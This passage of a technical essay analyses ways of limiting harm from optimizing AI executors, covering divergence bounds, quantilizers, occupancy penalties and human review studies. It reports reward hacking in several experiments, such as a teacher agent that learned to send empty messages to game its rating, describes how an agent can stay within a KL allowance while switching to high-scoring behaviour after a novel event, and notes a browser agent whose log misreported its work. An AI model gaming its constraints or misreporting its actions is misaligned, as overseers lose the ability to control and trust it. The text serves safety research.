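The objection does rule out unlimited harm at a fixed divergence. If harm can't exceed $M$, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, so the expected harm rises by at most

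$$M \sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$$

For the rare disaster, this gives a bound of $10^6 \times \sqrt{0.0128/2}$, or about 80,000. Knowing that the base policy's expected harm is only 0.001 lowers the bound to 1,000, which the executor in the example reaches. Even with a finite maximum harm, then, a divergence of 0.013 nats permits a millionfold increase in expected harm.

A smaller limit would reduce the harm, but holding the expected harm to 1 would take a limit of about 0.000006 nats. With that much divergence, an executor could raise a coin's chance of heads from 50% to only about 50.2%.

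Reducing the maximum harm works better. If keeping copies elsewhere cuts the company's worst loss from a million to 1,000, the same shift in probability adds only 1 to the expected harm.

### Quantilizers

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it can stay small even when one ratio is enormous. Limiting the ratio directly prevents this. The best-known method is Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, summarized in *New paper* (2015) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI safety. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's plans by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ (the top 10% if $q$ is 0.1), keeping the base policy's relative probabilities.

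The top fraction has a total base probability of $q$. To make the probabilities add up to 1, the quantilizer divides each of them by $q$, and it gives every other plan a probability of zero. Therefore $P(p) \le Q(p)/q$ for every plan, and if harm is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[h] = \sum_p P(p)\,h(p) \le \sum_p \frac{Q(p)}{q}\,h(p) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_Q[h]$$

With $q = 0.1$, the probability of the rare disaster rises from $10^{-9}$ to at most $10^{-8}$, and the expected harm from 0.001 to at most 0.01. This is true even if the disastrous repair has the highest score. The bound doesn't require harm to have a maximum, and its only assumption about tails is that the base policy's expected harm is finite.

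A simple way to get the same guarantee is to draw ten repairs from the base policy and carry out the one with the best score. The chosen repair can't do more harm than all ten would do in total, and the expected total is ten times the base policy's expected harm.

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other method offers a better guarantee in this setting. If a method makes some plan more than $1/q$ times as likely as the base policy does, all the unmentioned harm might be in that plan. If a method chooses plans that the base policy never would, nothing limits the harm.

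The proof relies on harm being non-negative. Suppose half of the base policy's repairs have an unmentioned benefit of 100 and the other half have an unmentioned harm of 100. The average harm is zero, so a bound of ten times the average is also zero, but the quantilizer might choose only from the harmful half. Carey shows that when unmentioned effects can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation of the base policy keeps a guarantee. Counting harms separately, so that benefits can't cancel them, avoids the problem but requires a base policy whose harms alone are acceptable.

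Repeated choices weaken the bound. Suppose a job needs three separate repairs, and disaster follows only if all three take an unusual form. Under the base policy, each repair independently has a one in a thousand chance of taking that form, so the probability of disaster is $10^{-9}$. An executor that quantilizes each repair with $q = 0.1$ can raise each chance to one in a hundred, and the probability of disaster to $10^{-6}$. The expected harm is then 1, instead of the 0.01 that a single tenfold increase would give. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes quantilizing over combinations of actions to account for such dependence. If later breakdowns are unpredictable, the executor could instead use a larger $q$ for each repair. With $q = 0.46$, three repairs can multiply the probability of disaster by about ten at most.

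People also have to know how harmful the base policy is, because the quantilizer's expected harm is only guaranteed to be at most ten times as large. If engineers have made 3,000 repairs without a disaster, they can be 95% confident that the probability of a disaster is below about one in a thousand per repair. If a disaster's harm is $10^6$, that only limits the base policy's expected harm to 1,000 per repair and the quantilizer's to 10,000.

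### Rényi divergence

Between KL divergence and a strict limit on the ratio is a family of measures called *Rényi divergences*. For an order $\alpha$ greater than 1,

$$D_\alpha(P \| Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \ln \sum_p Q(p) \left( \frac{P(p)}{Q(p)} \right)^\alpha$$

Raising the ratio to a power gives large ratios more weight. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the measure becomes KL divergence. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio, which a quantilizer controls. At $\alpha = 2$, it is closely related to chi-squared divergence.

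The table compares the executor that makes the rare disaster likelier with a quantilizer that picks from the top 10%.

| | Executor that raises the disaster to $10^{-3}$ | Quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.001 | 0.9 |
| KL divergence | 0.013 | 2.3 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| Largest probability ratio | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Expected harm (base policy: 0.001) | 1,000 | at most 0.01 |

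The quantilizer is much further from the base policy than the other policy is by total variation and KL divergence, although its expected harm is at least 100,000 times smaller. Rényi divergence of order 2 and the largest ratio correctly place the more harmful policy further away. An executor that had to keep its Rényi divergence of order 2 within 0.013 could raise the disaster's expected harm only to about 3.6, compared with 1,000 under the same limit on KL divergence.

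Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that a limit on Rényi divergence restores a bound for some heavy tails. They require a number $\theta > 0$ and a scale $K$ for which

$$\Pr(|X| \ge t) \le 2 \exp\left( -(t/K)^\theta \right)$$

under the base policy. When $\theta$ is 1, the tail is exponential. When it is below 1, the tail is heavy. If the reward $r$, measured from its average under the base policy, meets this condition with a spread of at most $C$, then

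$$\mathbb{E}_P[r] - \mathbb{E}_Q[r] \le C \left( 2^{1/\theta} \left[ D_\alpha(P \| Q) + C_{\alpha,\theta} \right]^{1/\theta} + 2 \right)$$

where $C_{\alpha,\theta}$ is a constant that depends only on $\alpha$ and $\theta$. The proof works equally well with harm in place of reward.

The condition excludes tails that fall as a power of the harm. One example is the heavy tail in the earlier table, where a harm ten times as large is a hundred times rarer. Hölder's inequality gives a finite bound for that tail if the order is above 2, and a heavier tail needs a higher order.

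The bound from Zhang and colleagues rules out unlimited increases, but it doesn't guarantee that a small divergence means a small increase. If $\alpha$ is 2 and $\theta$ is 0.5, the right-hand side is at least $8.9C$ even when the two policies are identical and the true increase is zero. Proving that a repair's effect is small would require a sharper result.

The highest-scoring policies under each kind of limit also reweight plans differently. With a KL limit, the best policy multiplies each plan's base probability by an exponential of its score. With a Rényi limit of order 2, the multiplier is zero below some threshold and rises linearly above it. A quantilizer's multiplier is also zero below a threshold, but constant above it. Suppose two plans score 10 and 20 and the threshold is 8. The Rényi policy's multiplier is six times as large for the better plan as for the other, and the quantilizer's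 is the same for both. The KL policy's multiplier could be about 22,000 times as large for the better plan, if each point of score adds 1 to the exponent.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. They raised the reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th and 10th powers to make the tails heavy, and used a stronger reward model to evaluate the answers. With a KL penalty, the evaluation score first rose and then collapsed as the model moved away from its base policy, while the training reward generally kept rising. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the evaluation score typically rose and levelled off. They saw a similar contrast when a model learned to write sequences of tokens that exploited flaws in a reward model.

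These results support the theory, but the evaluator was another reward model rather than a group of people, and the researchers created the heavy tails themselves in the main experiment. They also gave every penalty the same weight. Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL divergence for the same pair of policies, so the Rényi penalties were stricter, which may explain part of the difference.

### The price in usefulness

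A limit on the probability ratio restricts good repairs as much as bad ones. If the base policy would make an excellent repair once in a million cases, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ makes it at most once in 100,000. It cannot make a repair that no engineer would have thought of. An executor can't be free in general to make rare, excellent repairs and keep this guarantee against rare, terrible ones, because the guarantee doesn't distinguish between them.

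Taylor's guarantee, as Carey presents it, helps people choose $q$. If the base policy's repairs do an average unscored harm of $k$, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its average score minus $k/q$. Suppose $k$ is 2 and the average score is 10 for all repairs, 14 for the top half and 25 for the top tenth. The guaranteed values are then 8, 10 and 5, so the top half is the best choice, even though the top tenth scores higher. *Another view of quantilizers* derives the same method for people who know only that a score is accurate on average over the base policy and who want to be safe against the worst error consistent with that knowledge.

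Carey's experiments suggest that the gain over simple imitation may be modest. They used three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores, such as rewarding a hopping robot for leaning forward, which made it fall over. In all three tasks, quantilizers trained on human demonstrations did better than agents that simply optimized the flawed score. But a quantilizer clearly beat an agent that imitated all the demonstrations only in the hopping task, and only when it used the top 1%. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee.

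*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing adds little to a good generative model. Stronger selection makes the output more capable but moves it further from what people trust, and finding a plan in the top thousandth takes about 1,000 samples. A reply to the essay objects that quantilizers are meant to be safer than unrestricted optimizers, not safer than the model they sample from. This objection seems right for plan repair, where the alternative is an executor that takes the highest-scoring repair within its edit limit.

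*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes setting $q$ according to the score's measured reliability, so that a more reliable score permits stronger selection. It concedes that the capability lost to the limit will tempt people to bypass it.

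## What happened when trained agents were held close to a trusted policy

The bounds in the previous section compare whole plans, but most trained agents have no written plan. They choose one action at a time, and developers usually keep them near a base policy by comparing the probabilities that the agent and the base policy assign to the next action. Developers can instead compare how often the agent and the base policy end up in each situation. In some tasks, the agent improved on the base policy under only one of these two comparisons.

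### Small changes in actions, large changes in states

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. An agent sets the insulin doses, and its score penalizes the price of insulin, so it learns to make each dose slightly smaller than the base policy would. Over time, though, the patient's glucose level moves far outside the healthy range.

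A simpler example, adapted from one of the paper's proofs, shows the mechanism. A machine almost always starts in good condition and never recovers once it enters a bad one. Runs last 100 steps on average. At each step in the good condition, the base policy has a 1% chance of taking an action that ruins the machine, so the machine spends about half its time in each condition. If an agent raises that chance to 2%, the KL divergence between the two policies' choices is only 0.004 nats at each step, but the machine spends two-thirds of its time in the bad condition. If runs last 10,000 steps and the chances are 0.01% and 0.02%, the divergence per step falls to 0.00004 nats, and the machine still spends two-thirds of its time in the bad condition.

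Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this problem affects almost any limit on actions. Their theorem covers any penalty that rises with the average divergence per step, for a large family of divergences that includes KL, chi-squared and total variation. For each of these, a policy in some environment gains on the penalized score while doing worse than the base policy by the standard people care about. The theorem doesn't show that limits on actions fail in every environment, and it concerns an average over steps. In the machine example, the total divergence over a run is about 0.13 nats in both versions, so a limit on the total would at least not become weaker as runs get longer.

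### A guarantee based on occupancy

The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often it takes each action in each state:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{s_t = s,\ a_t = a\}\right]$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. A policy's reward is the average of the reward function over the occupancy measure. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same reward under any reward function, even one nobody has managed to write down, whereas two policies with similar action probabilities may earn different rewards.

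Laidlaw and colleagues measure the difference between two occupancy measures by chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \| \mu_0) = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\left(\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_0(s,a)\right)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)}$$

where $\mu_0$ belongs to the base policy. Dividing by $\mu_0$ makes it expensive to visit situations that the base policy rarely enters. For the rare disaster in the previous section, which the executor made a million times more likely, chi-squared divergence is about 1,000, compared with 0.013 nats for KL.

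Their theorem also needs a measure of how good the agent's score is. They assume that, in the situations the base policy visits, the score and the true reward have a correlation of $r$, where $r$ is above 0. Let $G_{\text{score}}$ be the agent's gain in score over the base policy and $G_{\text{true}}$ its gain in true reward, both in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

$$G_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(G_{\text{score}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

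The proof splits the score into a part that follows the true reward and a leftover part. The leftover has variance $1-r^2$ under the base policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, changing the occupancy measure can raise the leftover's average by at most $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Any further gain in the score has to come from the true reward.

Suppose the correlation is 0.8. If an agent raises its score by 0.8 standard deviations at a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true reward must rise by at least (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.25 standard deviations. If a second agent raises its score by 1.0 at a divergence of 4, the lower bound is (1.0 − 1.2) / 0.8 = −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen even though the score rose more.

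The theorem is hard to apply because designers can't observe the true reward, so they don't know $r$ exactly. The agent also can't take any action that the base policy never takes in the same state, because a single such action makes the divergence infinite. Even if the agent avoids these actions, progress isn't certain. For every $r$, Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments in which some policy improves both the score and the true reward, but no policy brings the bound above zero.

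### Five simulated tasks

To test the theory, Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on five tasks in which optimizing the score freely leads to bad results:

| Task | Score the agent optimized | True reward | Base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars among human drivers at a highway on-ramp | Average speed | Short commutes | Imitation of a standard model of human driving |
| Setting lockdown rules in a pandemic | Leaves out political costs | Includes political costs | Imitation of real and hand-written strategies |
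| Setting insulin doses | Gives priority to saving money on insulin | Low health risk | Imitation of a standard controller |
| Answering questions as a chatbot | Rating by a small reward model | Rating by a much larger one | Language model trained on example answers |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | Tomatoes that appear watered | Tomatoes actually watered | Policy trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions |

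The agents were penalized for differing from the base policy rather than held to a fixed limit. Differences in actions are simple to penalize because both policies' action probabilities are available. Differences in occupancy are harder to compute, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network, a discriminator, to tell the agent's situations from the base policy's. Its output estimates the ratio between the two occupancy measures, and the training program subtracts a penalty based on that ratio from the agent's score.

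The following table gives true rewards, where higher is better. Each figure is the median of five training runs at the penalty strength that worked best. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No constraint | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
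| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State-action occupancy, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
| State-action occupancy, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

The difference between penalizing actions and penalizing state-action occupancy is clearest in the glucose task. Without a constraint, the agent's true reward fell from −72.6 to −599.0. A strong penalty on actions prevented that collapse, but Laidlaw and colleagues tried 14 strengths of the KL penalty and seven of the chi-squared penalty on actions, and none beat the base policy. With the chi-squared penalty on state-action occupancy, the reward rose to −47.6, about 86% of the way from the base policy's reward to that of an agent trained on the true reward.

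In traffic, penalties on actions helped. The unconstrained agent stopped a car on the on-ramp indefinitely, which kept the highway fast but left everyone behind that car waiting. A KL penalty on actions improved the true reward from the base policy's −2.28 to −1.33, close to the −1.15 achieved with an occupancy penalty. Every KL strength tested, over a 40-fold range, beat the base policy. The action penalty probably helped because human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on an on-ramp, so the harmful behaviour requires unusual actions. In the glucose task, the harmful behaviour consists of ordinary doses that are slightly too small.

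Occupancy penalties had weaknesses too. In traffic, a chi-squared penalty on states alone gave a reward of only −2.18, worse than either penalty on actions. In the glucose task, the chi-squared penalty on state-action occupancy worked best at a strength of 0.01. The reward was −93.3 at 0.0025 and −113.3 at 0.05, both worse than the base policy. In the pandemic task, the best occupancy penalty, a KL penalty on states, gave a reward of −10.24, which closed only about a fifth of the gap to an agent trained on the true reward.

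For chatbots, action closeness and occupancy closeness are the same. A chatbot in this kind of training gets a question, writes one answer and receives a rating, so its actions don't affect which question comes next. The KL version of this equivalence also holds if each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two to differ once developers trained language models as agents that use tools or hold long conversations. The same applies to an executor that runs a plan in the world.

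The choice of divergence still mattered for the chatbot. In a comparison judged by another language model, the versions trained with a chi-squared penalty beat the base policy between 52.0% and 54.0% of the time. The median with a KL penalty was similar, at 51.5%, but one of the five runs won only 11.9% of the time.

### Tests of the occupancy method in 2026

Two later papers make these results look less secure. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) retested the method in the same five environments and found that some agents still entered situations the base policy never visits, where the theorem offers no protection. The discriminator hadn't been trained enough to estimate the occupancy ratio accurately. When they trained it for longer, the agents spent much less time in such situations.

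Liu and colleagues also object that the original experiments used the true reward to pick the penalty strength. A designer who could measure the true reward wouldn't need a proxy for it. The best occupancy figures therefore show what was achievable with a penalty strength that a designer might not have found. The objection doesn't affect the glucose result, where action penalties failed at every strength.

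They propose training the agent against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with its score. This leads to a slightly tighter guarantee:

$$G_{\text{true}} \ge r\,G_{\text{score}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G_{\text{score}}^2}$$

For the first agent in the earlier example, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.25 to 0.28. In tests, the new method had better worst-case results than the original and was competitive on the true reward. The worst-case advantage comes partly from the method optimizing for that measure. The evaluation left out runs in which an agent entered situations the base policy never visits, and reported separately how common those situations were.

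A deeper problem is that a good policy can be as far from the base policy as a harmful one. Suppose the base policy scores 10, a real improvement scores 14 at a distance of 2, and a harmful policy scores 30 at a distance of 3. The improvement beats the base policy only if the penalty is below 2 per unit of distance, and beats the harmful policy only if the penalty is above 16. No penalty meets both conditions, so none selects the improvement, just as none selected repair B in the first section.

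In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) trained a safe policy, a harmful policy and a policy that optimized the true reward in each of four small grid worlds. They then looked for a divergence penalty that would rank the true-reward policy first. They repeated this for 10 training runs per world, with two measures of divergence and two ways of adding randomness to the policies. A suitable penalty existed in only about a quarter of the cases, and in none of the cases from a world where a switch makes worthless rocks appear valuable.

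This test ranked finished policies and didn't retrain any agent with the penalty, so training might still have found a modest improvement in between. The results suggest that occupancy closeness works best when good behaviour is already near the base policy. In the tomato task from Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, the base policy was a well-trained policy with some random actions added.

Opryshko and colleagues' own method checks an agent's surprising experiences instead of using distance from a trusted policy. It trains two copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without, and rejects the experience if the copy trained with it would do worse by the agent's current standards. The method prevented the harmful behaviour in all four grid worlds and in three simulated robot tasks. However, it needs initial data in which nothing has gone wrong, and it accepts harmful behaviour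 that already rates well by the agent's current standards.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) addresses tasks that have no high-performing base policy. It repairs the score instead. People compare the agent's runs with those of a mediocre reference policy, and a program learns a correction to the score from their preferences. For an optimizing repairer, this would mean changing the score to include the archives after somebody notices that a repair deleted them.

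### When the trusted policy is an imitation

Most of the base policies in these experiments imitated something people trusted. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when an agent stays close to an imitator that is uncertain about the people it imitates.

An executor can be close to a policy that imitates trusted engineers well and still be far from the engineers. Suppose a company's engineers would never delete the archives, but an imitator trained on their records gives deletion a probability of 1 in 1,000 because it has too few examples to rule out deletion. The imitator is excellent by the usual training measure, since the KL divergence from the engineers to the imitator is 0.001 nats. An executor that always deletes the archives has a divergence of only $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$ nats from the imitator, but its divergence from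 the engineers is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues also show why total variation distance would be a poor replacement for KL divergence. Under a total variation limit, an optimizing agent raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for its flawed objective, even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. Moving 1% of probability uses the same amount of the limit whichever action receives it, so the agent does best by moving it to the top-scoring action.

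The engineers in the previous section move the backup in 90% of cases, ask for help in 9% and delete old archives in 1%. If deletion has the highest score and asking for help the lowest, an executor with a total variation limit of 0.05 raises deletion from 1% to 6% and cuts requests for help from 9% to 4%. The bound in the previous section still holds, so the added harm is at most 5% of the maximum. The theorem shows that the executor uses its whole allowance to make the highest-scoring action more likely. A KL limit at least rules out any action that has zero probability under the base policy.

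### Waiting for something new

A KL limit has a different weakness, which Cohen and colleagues demonstrate with an idealized imitator. The imitator considers every computer program that could have produced the behaviour of the people it imitates, and gives each one a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. It then updates the weights as it observes the people.

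The proof works by giving each of these programs a twin:

1. Choose a simple event $E$ that has never happened, such as the clock reaching a certain round number.
2. For every program, the twin behaves identically until $E$ happens. After that, it searches for actions that do nearly as well as possible on the agent's flawed objective.
3. The twin needs only $\Delta$ more bits than the original, so its starting weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times as large.
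4. Until $E$ happens, each program and its twin make the same predictions. No amount of data about past behaviour can change their relative weights.
5. When $E$ happens, the twins together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight, so the imitator gives at least that much probability to a switch to near-optimal behaviour.

The KL divergence between an agent that makes this switch and the imitator is therefore at most $\Delta \ln 2$ nats over the rest of the agent's life. The extra length $\Delta$ includes the bits needed to describe the event, the objective and the target score, plus a constant for the search program. If these came to 20 bits, the agent would need at most 13.9 nats. Until the event occurs, it can copy the imitator and use none of its KL allowance.

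More training data barely helps, because the argument requires only an event that hasn't happened yet. The simplest such event becomes more complex over time, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous amounts of driving data.

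Here the imitator itself gives too much probability to bad behaviour, whereas in the heavy-tail problem in the previous section, KL divergence failed even with a trustworthy base policy. A quantilizer using the same imitator could multiply the probability of bad behaviour by at most $1/q$.

The theorem concerns an imitator that nobody can build, since it considers infinitely many programs. It also shows only that an agent can behave near-optimally while staying close to that imitator. Whether that behaviour is dangerous depends on the objective, and Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier arguments that maximizing an incomplete objective tends to lead to bad outcomes.

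### The teacher who said nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for a milder version of this effect in a real language model. An agent based on Mixtral, an open model, played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral played the student. Another program rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. The base policy was the unmodified model writing the teacher's lines.

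The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. They then built a network that can't exceed a total KL allowance for the whole conversation, and tested allowances of 10 and 20 nats.

When allowed to diverge from the trusted policy by 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, and the rating program gave each one a neutral 0.5. This raised the total score because conversations ended after 256 tokens, and shorter turns left room for more replies. In a hypothetical case, 20 empty replies would score 10 points in total, while five warm replies rated 0.9 each would score 4.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns.

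The agent used much of its allowance in the first few turns. A teacher who suddenly falls silent is unlikely under the base policy, but after several empty turns another is likely, so staying silent added almost nothing to the divergence. An allowance of 10 nats was too small for the agent to achieve the single spacing or guarantee an empty reply, but it used nearly all of that allowance to move in that direction and succeeded part of the time.

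GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations with no guidance on what to prefer beyond the question it was asked. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the teacher with the larger allowance, treating the base policy as having an allowance of zero. The margins of error are 2 to 5 percentage points.

| | 10 nats against base | 20 nats against base | 20 nats against 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
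| Better teacher | 15.3% | 11.3% | 17.7% |
| More complex or unpredictable | 29.0% | 4.0% | 14.3% |

Cohen and colleagues then retrained the agents on conversations twice as long with the same total divergence allowance, which halved the average divergence allowed per token. The share of turns the teacher left empty still stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, since more of the conversation came after the switch to silence. They conclude that developers should look at the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

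They also argue that the agent was further from real teachers than from the model imitating them. With an allowance of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base policy does once in about 22,000 conversations. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps sending empty replies. They didn't examine the training data, so this is a judgment.

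The experiment was small, with three training runs at 20 nats and four at 10. Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the four because its agent had learned to earn much less reward than the others. That is reasonable for studying well-optimized agents, but it leaves out a case in which the limit may have looked more effective. The experiment also tested only part of the theory. It showed an agent steering an imitator into a simple pattern while diverging little from it, but not that high-scoring behaviour is simple in general. The models were from 2024, and Cohen and colleagues considered them too weak to show the full failure.

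### An imitator that asks for help

Their proposed remedy is to change the imitator. Instead of averaging over its theories about what people would do, it keeps a set of the most plausible ones and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

$$\nu_\alpha(a) = \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_\alpha} \nu(a)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_\alpha$ is the set of plausible theories, and a smaller $\alpha$ keeps more of them. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks a person what to do.

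Suppose that under one theory the engineers move the backup in 90% of cases and delete archives in 10%, and under another they always move the backup. An imitator that weights the theories equally would delete archives in 5% of cases. The cautious imitator would move the backup in 90% of cases, ask in 10% and never delete archives. An executor that always moves the backup diverges from the cautious imitator by only 0.105 nats, but any chance of deleting archives would make the divergence infinite.

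If the true description of the engineers is in the set, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the engineers would, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the engineers. With a small enough $\alpha$, the true description stays in the set with high probability if it was among the theories at the start.

The drawback is that somebody has to answer the questions. An earlier theorem by Cohen and two colleagues shows that if $p_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$, the sum of $p_t^3$ over all time is finite. Requests therefore eventually become rare, but there can still be many of them. For example, a rate of $t^{-0.4}$ satisfies this condition and means about 100 requests in the first 1,000 steps, with a 6% chance of another at step 1,000.

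The exact method is also impossible to compute. Cohen and colleagues suggest that separately trained models might approximate the set of theories, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because every model might miss the same explanation. They also accept that the limit would hold back an agent that could do much better than people.

### From trained policies to edited plans

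None of these experiments used a written plan or counted edits, so they bear on edit limits only by analogy. An edit limit most resembles action closeness, since both compare the executor's actions rather than where those actions lead. But the glucose agent failed through many small changes, and an edit limit that counted each altered dose would have stopped it after a few. The danger returns if the plan contains a rule for calculating doses, because a single edit can then reduce every dose by 5%.

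Deleting the archives is much further from the engineers' habits than moving the backup when measured by occupancy closeness, as it is when measured by total variation distance. If only final states are compared, the chi-squared divergence is 1/0.9 − 1 = 0.11 for an executor that always moves the backup and 1/0.01 − 1 = 99 for one that always deletes the archives. Like counting states, this works only if the state description includes the archives.

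The silence experiment is relevant to any edit allowance that an executor can use all at once. Like the teacher's first silent turns, an edit that replaces the rest of the plan with a script counts once and changes everything after it. The experiment is also a reason to set a single edit limit for the whole job, counted from the original plan.

The theorem about new events applies more directly to repairs than to most other work. An executor needs to repair a plan when something happens that the approved version didn't allow for, and records of past repairs may contain nothing similar. A policy that imitates the engineers is least reliable in those cases. Asking for help is easier to arrange here than in many other settings because the people who approved the plan can answer, but in the database example each question would prolong the outage.

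## Writing a repair rule that limits effects

Users at the company would have to wait for an answer each time if the executor had to ask about every repair to the database plan, but if it never had to ask, what happened to the archives would depend on its score. The repair rule's drafter has to decide which changes justify making users wait. The number of edits can help with that decision, as can which step changes, how the change affects the world, and which repairs came before.

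### A list short enough to read

An edit limit keeps the list of changes short, which is useful if somebody reads it. It also prevents the executor from burying one important change among fifty trivial ones. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that when programmers mix unrelated changes into one submission, reviewers are more likely to miss a critical one.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 pull requests, which are sets of code changes that programmers submit for review. Each additional file in a set reduced the odds of a reviewer commenting on any given file by about 8.7%, so ten more files cut the odds by about 60%. But files in sets of about ten were the least likely to need a bug fix later, and the risk was higher in much smaller sets as well as much larger ones. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a very small change may not give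 reviewers enough context to judge it. A one-line repair such as "delete the archives" could have the same problem.

People often miss the change that matters, even when they have little to read. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the supplied tests didn't catch. One program added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Participants corrected only 28 of the 71 mistakes, although each task involved a single function. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

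In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the code beyond the required tests, but often only by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the refund mistake, because the balance should have been zero. The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results. It also ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the average depends heavily on which mistakes the researchers planted.

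A better display may not help much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that operates a web browser. One participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, but the cart contained two. The last study tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and those who missed an error were more confident than before.

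If engineers rely on a short list of edits, the list should come from the servers' own records rather than from the executor, and it should state the effect of each edit. "Delete the archives" looks like routine cleanup, but "remove every backup from before today" gives engineers a reason to stop the repair. They also need to see the list before the edits are made, because seeing it afterward won't bring the archives back.

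### Weighting edits by their worst effect

A drafter can replace the plain count with a weighted one. Let $w_i$ be the largest harm that edit $i$ caused in testing, and let $W$ be the most harm people will accept without a new approval. The executor may then make any set of edits for which

$$\sum_i w_i \le W$$

In the earlier 100-step plan, a limit of $W = 30$ allows thirty edits with an effect of 1, or three with an effect of 10, but it never allows an edit to the critical step, which has an effect of 1,000. A plain limit of three edits forbids a fourth harmless edit but permits a total effect of 1,020.

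The weights can come from an exhaustive simulation or from an adversary like the one in SCRIM, but they are reliable only if the combined effect of several edits is the sum of their separate effects. Edits that do harm only in combination, such as skipping a check and using a less reliable copying method, need to be tested together and given a joint weight.

Marking the critical steps and requiring new approval for any edit to them is simpler than using weights. People can understand such a rule without knowing how anyone calculated the weights, and the executor can't offset a dangerous edit by making fewer or smaller edits elsewhere. But a list of protected steps would not have prevented the deletion of the archives, because the deletion adds a new step and leaves all eight approved steps unchanged. The rule therefore also has to cover kinds of action. Deleting data, spending money, changing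 who has access, and sending messages outside the company could all require approval wherever the executor inserts them.

The drawback is that the executor makes more requests. If half the steps are critical, it will stop often, and people may start approving its requests without reading them. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one person described checking an AI system's work at first, then leaving it alone once it seemed to be doing well.

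### Errors in the weights

A weight is a new proxy for harm, so Goodhart's law applies to it too. An optimizing repairer will tend to choose edits whose weights are too low.

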